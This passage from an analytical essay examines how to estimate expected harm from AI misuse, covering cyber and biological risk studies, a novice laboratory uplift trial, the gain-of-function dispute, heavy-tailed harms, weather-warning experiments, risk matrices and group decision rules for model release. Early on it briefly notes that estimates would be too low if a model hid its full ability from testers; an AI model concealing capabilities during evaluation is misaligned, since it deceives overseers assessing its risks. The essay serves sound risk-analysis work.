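An attack usually has several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If AI raises the chance at each of five steps from 50% to 60%, attempts succeed about 2.5 times as often.

Errors in the four main factors also multiply. Suppose each factor could be wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 9. If one mistake pushes all four in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81. For example, Murray and colleagues note that every estimate would be too low if testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model hid it.

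The same arithmetic makes it hard to be confident in a long safety argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all necessary and assumed to be independent. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component.

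The fifth step depends most on judgment. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as the ability to run a ransomware attack without human help, so experts have to supply that link.

### Human and AI estimates of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part, and these nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and give a range and a reason for every estimate. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. For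 the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is a particular problem for estimates of severity, because severity is a quantity and matters most for the strongest models.

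An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were outliers without being less sure of their estimates. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

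For the scenario that both the experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the model's figure for the increase in total harm from AI was sometimes less than a tenth of the experts'. No record of actual harm exists to show which was closer, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

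In two of those eight, the estimated harm was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates. These ranges left out the rare, very costly attacks, which lowered the average.

In one direct check of their process, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch some implausible numbers, but the check involved only one reviewer, and a wrong number that looks reasonable would be harder to spot.

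Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve in response, and both assumptions tend to make the harm look larger. The figures also cover only nine kinds of attack, while a developer deciding on a release needs an estimate of the total harm.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

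For biological dangers, most of the evidence comes from surveys of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study surveyed 22 generalist forecasters with strong records and the 46 experts mentioned earlier. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

Forecasters disagree widely around these medians. In a later survey of 77 forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the experts' starting figure in the 2025 study. But a quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005% or less, and a quarter at 1% or more. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a 0.005% chance gives 125 expected deaths a year and a 1% chance gives 25,000. That is a 200-fold difference, even after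 excluding the lowest and highest quarters of the answers and using the same death toll throughout.

The results of the two surveys are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists years before most participants in the 2025 study expected. The experts had estimated that this would raise the risk to about 1.5%, yet the later panel, surveyed after o3's result, still gave a median of 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but it suggests that people's forecasts for a hypothetical model can differ considerably from what they believe once such a model exists.

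### What a laboratory trial can settle

A trial can replace some of this judgment with measurement. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the main steps in making a virus.

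Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

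Other results were more favorable to AI. The group with AI did better at growing cells, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

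Even a range this wide can be enough to decide on a release. In the invented example of a capability threshold, 1% of novices could do the laboratory work with existing tools, and the company required more safeguards once a model raised the share above 3%. If the trial's ratio applied, the share with AI would be at most 2.35%, so the models would not need more safeguards. Righetti's estimate of deaths led to a stricter threshold of 1.4%, and the same trial would not show whether the models were below it.

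The trial measured only one factor in expected harm, how well novices can do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a whole project. The results don't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die in one. The participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for help, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much more capable models.

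The same forecasters had predicted, at the median, that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. So forecasters had expected high test scores too late and practical help too early, and no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both errors.

Learning the trial's result changed the forecasters' views on epidemics only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the institute wrote in its summary that most lowered them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before learning the result, even the 15 people who had predicted it best disagreed widely about epidemics. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70. Forecasters can evidently be right about the laboratory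 and still disagree about how many people would try or what would happen next.

If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk. That would be consistent with about a third of the risk growing in proportion to their success rate and the rest staying the same. Some of the rest presumably comes from accidents and from people who already have the skills.

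Trials are also slow. One of the organizers reports in METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organizer proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers can apply to every model. The organizer acknowledges that this makes sense only if developers can tighten safeguards after a release, which rules out models with downloadable weights.

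### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

Biologists have had a similar argument about experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. Scientists do this work to learn how pandemics might start, but an infected laboratory worker could cause one. Analysts had records of past laboratory infections, but their estimates of this risk still differ by a factor of millions.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of a dispute over how likely such research is to cause a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that one laboratory doing this research for a year had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this kind of research, used the same data in 2015 and concluded that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years. According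 to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, an assessment that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the risk from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, and deaths from an escaped influenza virus at 4 million to 80 million.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
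| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2 million to 1.4 billion | 200 to 1.4 million |
| Fouchier's probability, with the same death tolls | 1 in 33 billion | 2 million to 1.4 billion | 0.00006 to 0.04 |
| Gryphon Scientific, all US research | 0.002% to 0.1% | 4 million to 80 million | 80 to 80,000 |

The last column gives the product of the low ends and the product of the high ends. Rozell's summary gives 2,000 deaths as the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but the lowest probability times the lowest death toll is 200. Most of the uncertainty in their estimate comes from the death toll, which varies by a factor of 700, while the probability varies by a factor of 10.

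The two sides' estimates differ because they use different probabilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the general record of infections in high-security laboratories. Fouchier adjusted that record for the special precautions in his own work, which lowered the estimated risk by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million. Seven independent precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would produce a reduction of that size. But precautions can fail together, for example if a tired worker skips several on the same day. If all seven failed together in one case out of 1,000, they could not cut the risk by more than a factor of 1,000, however well each one worked alone.

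*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented human exposures to dangerous pathogens in laboratories between 1975 and 2016, including three outbreaks of SARS that began in laboratories in 2003 and 2004. This record makes a probability of 1 in 33 billion hard to accept, because the figure leaves almost no room for an unforeseen failure, though the record can't refute a claim about one unusually careful laboratory. The risk also accumulates across laboratories and years. Fourteen laboratories were modifying bird flu viruses to spread among mammals as of 2017, and at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, that many would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic within ten years.

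For most plausible benefits, the decision would depend on whose estimate is used. At $9 million a death, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of expected harm is $1.8 billion a year for one laboratory, while their highest death toll combined with Fouchier's probability gives less than $400,000. A laboratory whose research was worth $100 million a year would easily pass on the estimate using Fouchier's probability and fail badly on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Evidence about how often precautions fail, and whether they fail together, might settle the dispute, but better estimates of how many people a pandemic would kill could not.

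Fouchier's figure looks like an outlier beside Gryphon's assessment, whose lowest probability is about 660,000 times higher. Fouchier's figure covers one laboratory and Gryphon's a whole country, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Gryphon's range for expected deaths is still wide, spanning a factor of 1,000, equivalent to $720 million to $720 billion a year. The government had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 under a system of case-by-case review. That system set no numerical limit on expected deaths, so reviewers could consider Gryphon's figures but could not decide a proposal on them alone.

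A wide range of harm estimates becomes more useful when there is a safer way to get most of the benefit. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that experiments that endanger human life are justified only if their benefits outweigh the risk and safer methods cannot achieve them. Suppose all the American research was worth $5 billion a year. This falls inside Gryphon's range, so the estimate isn't precise enough to decide whether to allow the research. If safer experiments could provide nine tenths of the benefit at negligible risk, the dangerous ones would have to be justified by the remaining $500 million. That is less than Gryphon's lowest estimate, so the harm would outweigh the benefit.

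### When rare events dominate the average

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of heavy-tailed harms such as pandemics. Suppose that in the running example the harm, if it occurs, is always at least 100, and the chance that it exceeds some larger size x is

(100/x)^α

where a lower α means a heavier tail. The average harm is 100α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. Real harms have a ceiling, such as the world's population, but the average then depends heavily on where the ceiling is.

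| α | Median harm | Average harm | Share of the average from the worst 1% of cases | Expected net benefit of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 200 | 10% | +80 |
| 1.5 | 159 | 300 | 22% | +70 |
| 1.2 | 178 | 600 | 46% | +40 |
| 1.1 | 188 | 1,100 | 66% | −10 |

The median harm rises by only a third from the top row to the bottom, but the average rises more than fivefold and passes the break-even point of 1,000. An analyst who studied typical cases would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows, even though the right decision differs between them. The analyst would need records of roughly 500 past harms to tell an α of 1.1 from one of 1.2 with reasonable confidence, and no such records exist for the worst harms from AI.

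Expert surveys handle such harms poorly. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve with a fixed minimum and maximum to each estimated quantity, and the average of that curve is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6

For example, if the damage from an attack is most likely $4 million, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million, the average is about $6 million. Raising the maximum to $100 million raises the average to nearly $20 million. The average therefore depends largely on the maximum, which is the value experts have the least experience to judge, and it leaves out any attack that does more damage than the maximum. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed harms for a related reason. Experts must state how unsure they are about the average, which most people cannot work out intuitively when it depends on rare events.

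They recommend modeling the extreme cases separately and suggest that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. One such figure can be enough to decide against release. If there is a 3% chance that the harm, when it occurs, will exceed 50,000, those cases alone add at least 1,500 to the average. The developer should then withhold the model, whatever the other 97% of cases look like. It is harder to show that the average is low enough for release, because that estimate has to cover every size of harm.

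### Whether numbers are easier to correct

People who make these estimates know how uncertain they are. They defend them mainly by arguing that a number can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of a "significant" increase in harm is very hard to refute, while a forecast of a tenfold increase would clearly need review if damage stayed flat. They also expect published figures to help experts pinpoint their disagreements.

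The enhanced-pathogen dispute supports the second claim. Because both sides gave numbers, readers could see that they disagreed about precautions and not about the infection data. Readers could also find the tenfold discrepancy in the summary of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. If one side had called the risk "low" and the other "serious", readers could have seen neither point. Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude that credible figures for safety arguments are very hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves the argument.

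Finding a disagreement does not resolve it, though. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1% and another at 0.1%, the evidence would favor the lower figure by ten to one only after about 250 years without an epidemic.

Common crimes provide much faster feedback. But Murray and colleagues point out that AI models and crime statistics both change quickly, so a rise in attacks is hard to attribute to any particular level of AI ability. They propose recording predictions about controlled trials in advance, as the forecasters did for the laboratory trial. Those forecasters learned within months that they had overestimated the success rate with AI by a factor of five.

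This kind of correction works on one factor at a time, so it depends on the developer publishing the factors. If a developer announced only that it expected 500 deaths a year, and a trial then showed that novices were half as successful as it had assumed, outsiders would not know how far to revise the total. They also could not check whether the developer had shaded each factor slightly in its favor.

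## Whether people and groups choose better when given magnitudes

An accurate estimate of harm improves a release decision only if the people deciding understand it and act on it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such estimates improve people's decisions about releasing AI models. The closest is *RiskRAG* (2025), in which participants chose between two AI models for a particular use. They chose first from descriptions of the models, and then saw a short account of an incident and a risk report. For some, the report was the risk section of the model's existing documentation; for others, it came from a new tool. The study measured participants' confidence in their choice and how long they took. It cannot show whether a figure for harm improves a release decision, because participants were choosing a model to use and the experiment compared two kinds of written report.

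The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where people also have to choose between a costly precaution and the chance of a larger loss.

### Probabilities and advice in a road-salting game

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, compared plain forecasts with numerical probabilities and with direct advice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes in detail experiments that used the same task. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in six, or about 17%.

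All participants saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, and others saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. The table gives the results for the 150 participants who started with the more accurate forecasts.

| What participants saw besides the temperature | Average daily loss compared with the best choices | Salted needlessly when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when the chance was 17–23% |
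|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Chance of freezing, in percent | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Chance of freezing, in days out of 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Giving people probabilities cut their average loss by about a third. Advice made no statistically significant difference, although anyone who always followed it would have had no loss. People given probabilities also trusted the forecasts more.

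The probabilities helped least near the break-even point. Participants who saw percentages rarely wasted salt, but they failed to salt on 65% of the nights when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify it. Those who reported using a cut-off put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 people given probabilities reported comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. A safety committee could make the same mistake if it had a good estimate of the chance of harm but nobody had worked out the break-even point.

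The benefit also depended on the accuracy of the first forecasts people saw. The format made no significant difference for another 134 participants who started with less accurate forecasts, even after the forecasts improved. This is discouraging for AI, since the first estimates of harm from a new kind of model are likely to be the least accurate.

LeClerc then tried explaining the advice, telling some participants how the computer had calculated the 17% threshold and others why the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly reduced costs or increased trust. In a third experiment, people who got both advice and probabilities had average expected costs of $1,034 to $1,054 a day, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but this experiment had no group that got probabilities alone. LeClerc and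 Joslyn (2011) had reported in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that adding advice to probabilities brought no further improvement.

Advice may have failed because it often seemed wrong. With a threshold of only 17%, about 60% of the recommendations to salt came before a night without frost, and participants followed the advice for an average of only three days before abandoning it. In a later experiment, people who got 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations trusted the warnings less and made worse decisions than people who got 29 in 45, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The effect was moderate, as one might expect when the share of false alarms rose only from 64% to 68%.

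A threshold for rare AI disasters would produce even more false alarms. In the running example, with H at 1,000, the developer should withhold any model with more than a 10% chance of causing harm. Of the models with a 15% chance, 85 in 100 would have been harmless. Unlike the players, who saw every morning whether it had frozen, nobody finds out what a withheld model would have done. People might still lose trust in the threshold if a competitor released a similar model and nothing went wrong.

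These experiments support giving people probabilities, but probability is only one part of expected harm. Every player knew the exact size of the penalty. In a release decision, the size of the loss may be the most uncertain number, so studies that vary what people know about severity are more relevant.

### Adding severity to a warning

Many weather services used to issue a warning when a forecast measure, such as wind speed, passed a fixed limit. Some now also describe the likely damage. A warning based only on wind speed resembles a capability threshold, because people must work out the harm themselves.

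*The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* (Potter, Kreft and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 1,364 people in New Zealand about an imaginary windstorm. Half got a warning based on wind speed and half got one that described the storm's impacts. Describing the impacts made people more concerned and helped them understand what the storm might do, but it didn't make them more likely to say they would act.

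Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2018) found nearly the opposite in Switzerland. Describing the impacts significantly changed what people said they would do, but not how well they understood the warning. Advice on what to do changed both, and people benefited most from having the impacts and the advice together. In *Communicating Increased Risk* (2016), a study of American tornado warnings, participants played a factory operator deciding whether to send workers to shelter. They too were more likely to act when the warning described the impacts.

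All three studies used imaginary dangers. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with real wind warnings, sent through a Swiss weather app over one winter. The app randomly assigned users to a standard warning or one that also described impacts such as falling branches and damaged roofs. Of the 2,615 people whose answers the researchers analyzed, 1,426 said the warning mattered to their safety or routine. Among these people, describing impacts had no effect on whether they changed their plans.

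People responded somewhat more to warnings rated "severe" than to those rated "moderate". Since both versions of the warning already included this rating and some advice, the description of damage may have added little. A coarse rating might be enough to get people to act, though the severe warnings also came with stronger winds, which people could notice without the warning.

More action is not always better, since a developer that withheld every model after reading about the possible harm would often be choosing badly. Mu, Kaplan and Dankers (2018) studied the quality of choices more directly in a laboratory experiment. Participants decided whether to pay for protection from a storm, using warnings modeled on those of the UK's Met Office. Some warnings were only a color, and others showed the likelihood and impact on a grid. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*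 (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023) reports that the grid improved people's understanding and trust but not their scores on the task.

Taylor and colleagues' own experiment suggests one reason, which is that people may expect an event to be less severe when they learn it is unlikely. The Met Office issues the same amber warning for a likely storm with moderate impacts and an unlikely storm with severe ones. Taylor and colleagues described both kinds of storm in words to people in London and Yorkshire, as part of a study with 550 participants. People were less concerned about the unlikely severe storm and less inclined to protect themselves against it. They even rated its impacts as less severe, although the warning described them as worse.

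The worst harms from AI are also unlikely and severe, so readers who see probability and severity listed separately could discount the danger twice. Multiplying the two would prevent this by giving readers a single figure for expected harm, but none of these weather studies tested such a figure.

### Responding to size in proportion

People may also notice that one harm is larger than another without giving the larger one much more weight. William Desvousges and colleagues reported in 1993 that the amount people would pay to save birds barely changed when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. The respondents may have been deciding how much to give to a good cause rather than how much each bird was worth. Officials who allocate public money have less reason to answer this way, but they show a weaker form of the same pattern.

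Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American officials to value government programs with different impacts. The officials were 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When a program's impact rose by 1%, the officials' valuation rose by about 0.33% and the general public's by 0.21%. If the officials' rate held over a wide range, they would value a program with ten times the impact only about twice as much.

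Toma and Bell (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity*, then tested two ways of presenting the same information. One showed two programs side by side, and the other converted a program's total cost into an annual cost per person affected. These aids raised the officials' response from 0.33% to 0.53% and the public's from 0.21% to 0.42%.

The difference could change a release decision. Suppose a committee correctly treats a 10% chance of a harm of 500 as an expected harm of 50, but reacts to larger harms as weakly as the officials did. When H is 4,000, the expected harm is 400, but the committee would treat it as about 99. That is just below the benefit of 100, so the committee would release the model at an expected net loss of 300. With the stronger response that the aids produced, it would treat the harm as about 150 and withhold the model. A committee that calculated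 100 − 0.1H would also withhold it, without relying on its feeling for large numbers.

Estimates might also make people surer of their choices without improving them. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that the officials were markedly more likely to feel certain after using the aids. They had also become more sensitive to impact, so at least some of the added confidence was justified. Officials who knew the program area well were more sensitive to begin with, while experience evaluating programs made no difference. This is a reason for a release committee to include people who know the particular danger as well as people who know how to assess risks in general.

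### How coarse bands misrank risks

Many organizations sort dangers with a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of likelihood and severity bands a rating such as "medium" or "high". The EU's code of practice for AI lists a matrix as one acceptable form of risk estimate. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10%. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

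Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both probably count as frequent. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so its overall rating is medium, while the ten-pound spill gets a high rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

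Risk matrices perform worst when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms tend to be large. Cox shows that they can then do worse than choosing at random. The dangers from AI probably follow this pattern, ranging from frequent, smaller harms such as fraud to rare, large ones such as pandemics.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked how much this matters in practice. They placed 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in a matrix, using Canadian data on how common each was and their own scores for severity. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's argument, yet every infection in the medium band posed a larger risk than every infection in the low band. They found misrankings only when they added invented infections that fitted the general pattern of the data. But the low band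 covered risks that differed by up to a factor of 1,000, so a health service that treated them alike could spend its money badly.

Vatanpour and colleagues recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. A matrix may be good enough for identifying which dangers deserve attention, but it cannot show whether a danger outweighs a benefit unless its bands have numbers attached. The same is true of the verbal ratings in AI companies' risk reports.

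### Votes and numbers from a group

Release decisions usually involve several people. A company could ask each of its experts "Should we release this model?" and count the votes, or ask "How large is the expected net benefit?" and average the numbers. Votes are easier to collect but contain less information, and statisticians can calculate how much less.

Suppose n experts estimate a release whose true expected net benefit is v. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. The average of their numbers has a variance of

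s²/n

Now suppose that each expert votes for release if their own estimate is positive. When v is close to zero, the expected share of votes for release is about

1/2 + v/(s√(2π))

because 1/(s√(2π)) is the height of the normal curve at its center. The actual share varies around this value with a variance of about 1/(4n). Converting the share back into an estimate of v multiplies that variance by 2πs², which gives

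(π/2) × s²/n

The variance of the estimate from votes is therefore π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the average, so about 157 votes provide as much information as 100 numbers.

For a decision near the break-even point, this loss is noticeable but modest. If v is a tenth of s, the average of 100 numbers has the right sign 84% of the time, while a majority of 100 voters is right 79% of the time. A majority of 157 voters is also right 84% of the time. If an expert can vote in ten minutes but needs a day to produce a number, a company might do better by asking many more people to vote.

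Votes can even do better than an average when large errors are common. A double-exponential distribution has a sharper peak than the normal curve and fatter tails. More generally, near the break-even point one vote is worth

4f²s²

numbers in an average, where f is the height of the error curve at its center. This comes to 2/π, or about 0.64, for normal errors and 2 for double-exponential ones. In the second case, 50 votes are as informative as the average of 100 numbers. An expert who misreads a question can make an estimate wrong by a factor of ten and pull the average a long way, but still has only one vote.

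This is an argument against averaging numbers, not against asking for them. Anyone who has the numbers can count the positive ones to recover the votes, or take the median, which in large groups with double-exponential errors does about as well as voting. But if the group collects only votes and all 100 experts vote for release, nobody can tell whether they expect a net benefit of $1 million or $10 billion, and the company may need that figure to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

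Both methods work much less well if the experts make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 estimates is about as reliable as the average of five independent ones. Experts who have all read the same company's test results may share errors in this way, and adding more of them would help less than adding someone with different evidence.

### A majority for release with a negative average

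Majority voting can also go wrong when one person sees a danger much larger than the benefit. Suppose five judges consider a release with a benefit of 100.

| Judge | Estimated expected harm | Expected net benefit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +80 | Release |
| B | 30 | +70 | Release |
| C | 40 | +60 | Release |
| D | 60 | +40 | Release |
| E | 850 | −750 | Withhold |

The judges vote four to one for release, and their median estimate of the net benefit is +60, but their average estimate is −100. If each judge is equally likely to be right, the developer should withhold the model.

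Whether to trust the majority or the average depends on why Judge E disagrees. Judge E may have misplaced a decimal point, in which case the median is the better guide. But Judge E may also be the only one who knows of a way to turn the model's help into a working weapon, which would make the others' agreement very weak evidence. The group can use the judges' numbers to calculate how likely Judge E must be to be right before the developer should withhold the model. Since the other four expect an average net benefit of 62.5, that threshold is about 7.7%. At 5%, releasing still has an expected net benefit of about 22.

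A simple vote would show that one member objected, but not that the objection could outweigh the other four opinions combined. The numbers don't settle the dispute, but with them the group can see that it should hear Judge E's reasons before deciding. Epidemic forecasts are skewed in much the same way, with most answers low and a few very high, so the choice between a median and an average can determine which option looks better.

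### The unilateralist's curse

Unlike the judges, who had to reach one decision together, AI developers can each decide alone. If several have similar models, the most optimistic developer may release first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone wants what is best for society. They compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

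In an invented case, five developers could each publish the weights of a similar model. Publication would have a true expected net benefit of −$100 million. The developers' estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $100 million. Each one has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them thinks so is

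1 − 0.84⁵

or about 58%. The highest of the five estimates is about +$16 million on average, although the average of all five is −$100 million.

The table shows how often someone would publish the weights under different rules.

| Number of developers | Each acts on its own estimate | Majority vote | Average of all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 41% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 1% |
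| 11 | 85% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

Each additional developer makes the mistake more likely if developers act alone and less likely if they pool their judgments. Averaging does best because errors in opposite directions cancel out, while a vote ignores the size of each estimate. Pooling rarely prevents a beneficial publication here. If publication had a true net benefit of $100 million, five developers would publish 97% of the time by majority vote and 99% of the time by averaging, compared with almost always if each acted alone.

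Competitors may be unable or unwilling to share their estimates, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues show that a developer can still reduce the problem by requiring a higher estimate of a release's value before it acts. It should ask what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the most favorable. In their example, projects are worth zero on average, and the true value of a project and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. Each agent should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four.

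If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50% if each acts on any positive estimate, and 9% if each acts only on an estimate above 1. To follow the second rule, a developer needs to know how far its estimate is above zero and how large its errors usually are. Magnitude estimates are therefore useful even when the only choice is whether to publish.

The model assumes that developers act for the common good, but those who profit from a release have a further reason to go ahead. It also assumes that their errors are independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test and made the same error, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16%. Finally, it assumes that a single release does all the harm, which is reasonable for published weights but less so for an AI model that the developer can withdraw.

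Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it was wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against Bostrom and colleagues' conclusion. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias toward it was useful. Whether such a bias would be useful in AI depends on whether developers are currently too reluctant or too eager to release models.

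Bostrom and colleagues would also consider giving a vote to people who could not act themselves but would live with the consequences. A vote among developers alone leaves out most of those who would bear the harm. It may also leave out the more cautious companies, if they decided not to build such a model.

The same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can block a release. Suppose all five members of a company's safety committee must approve a release whose true net benefit is $100 million. If their errors are the same size as the developers' were, all five will approve only 42% of the time, so the company will usually withhold a model it should release. If the committee averaged its members' estimates, it would approve the release 99% of the time.
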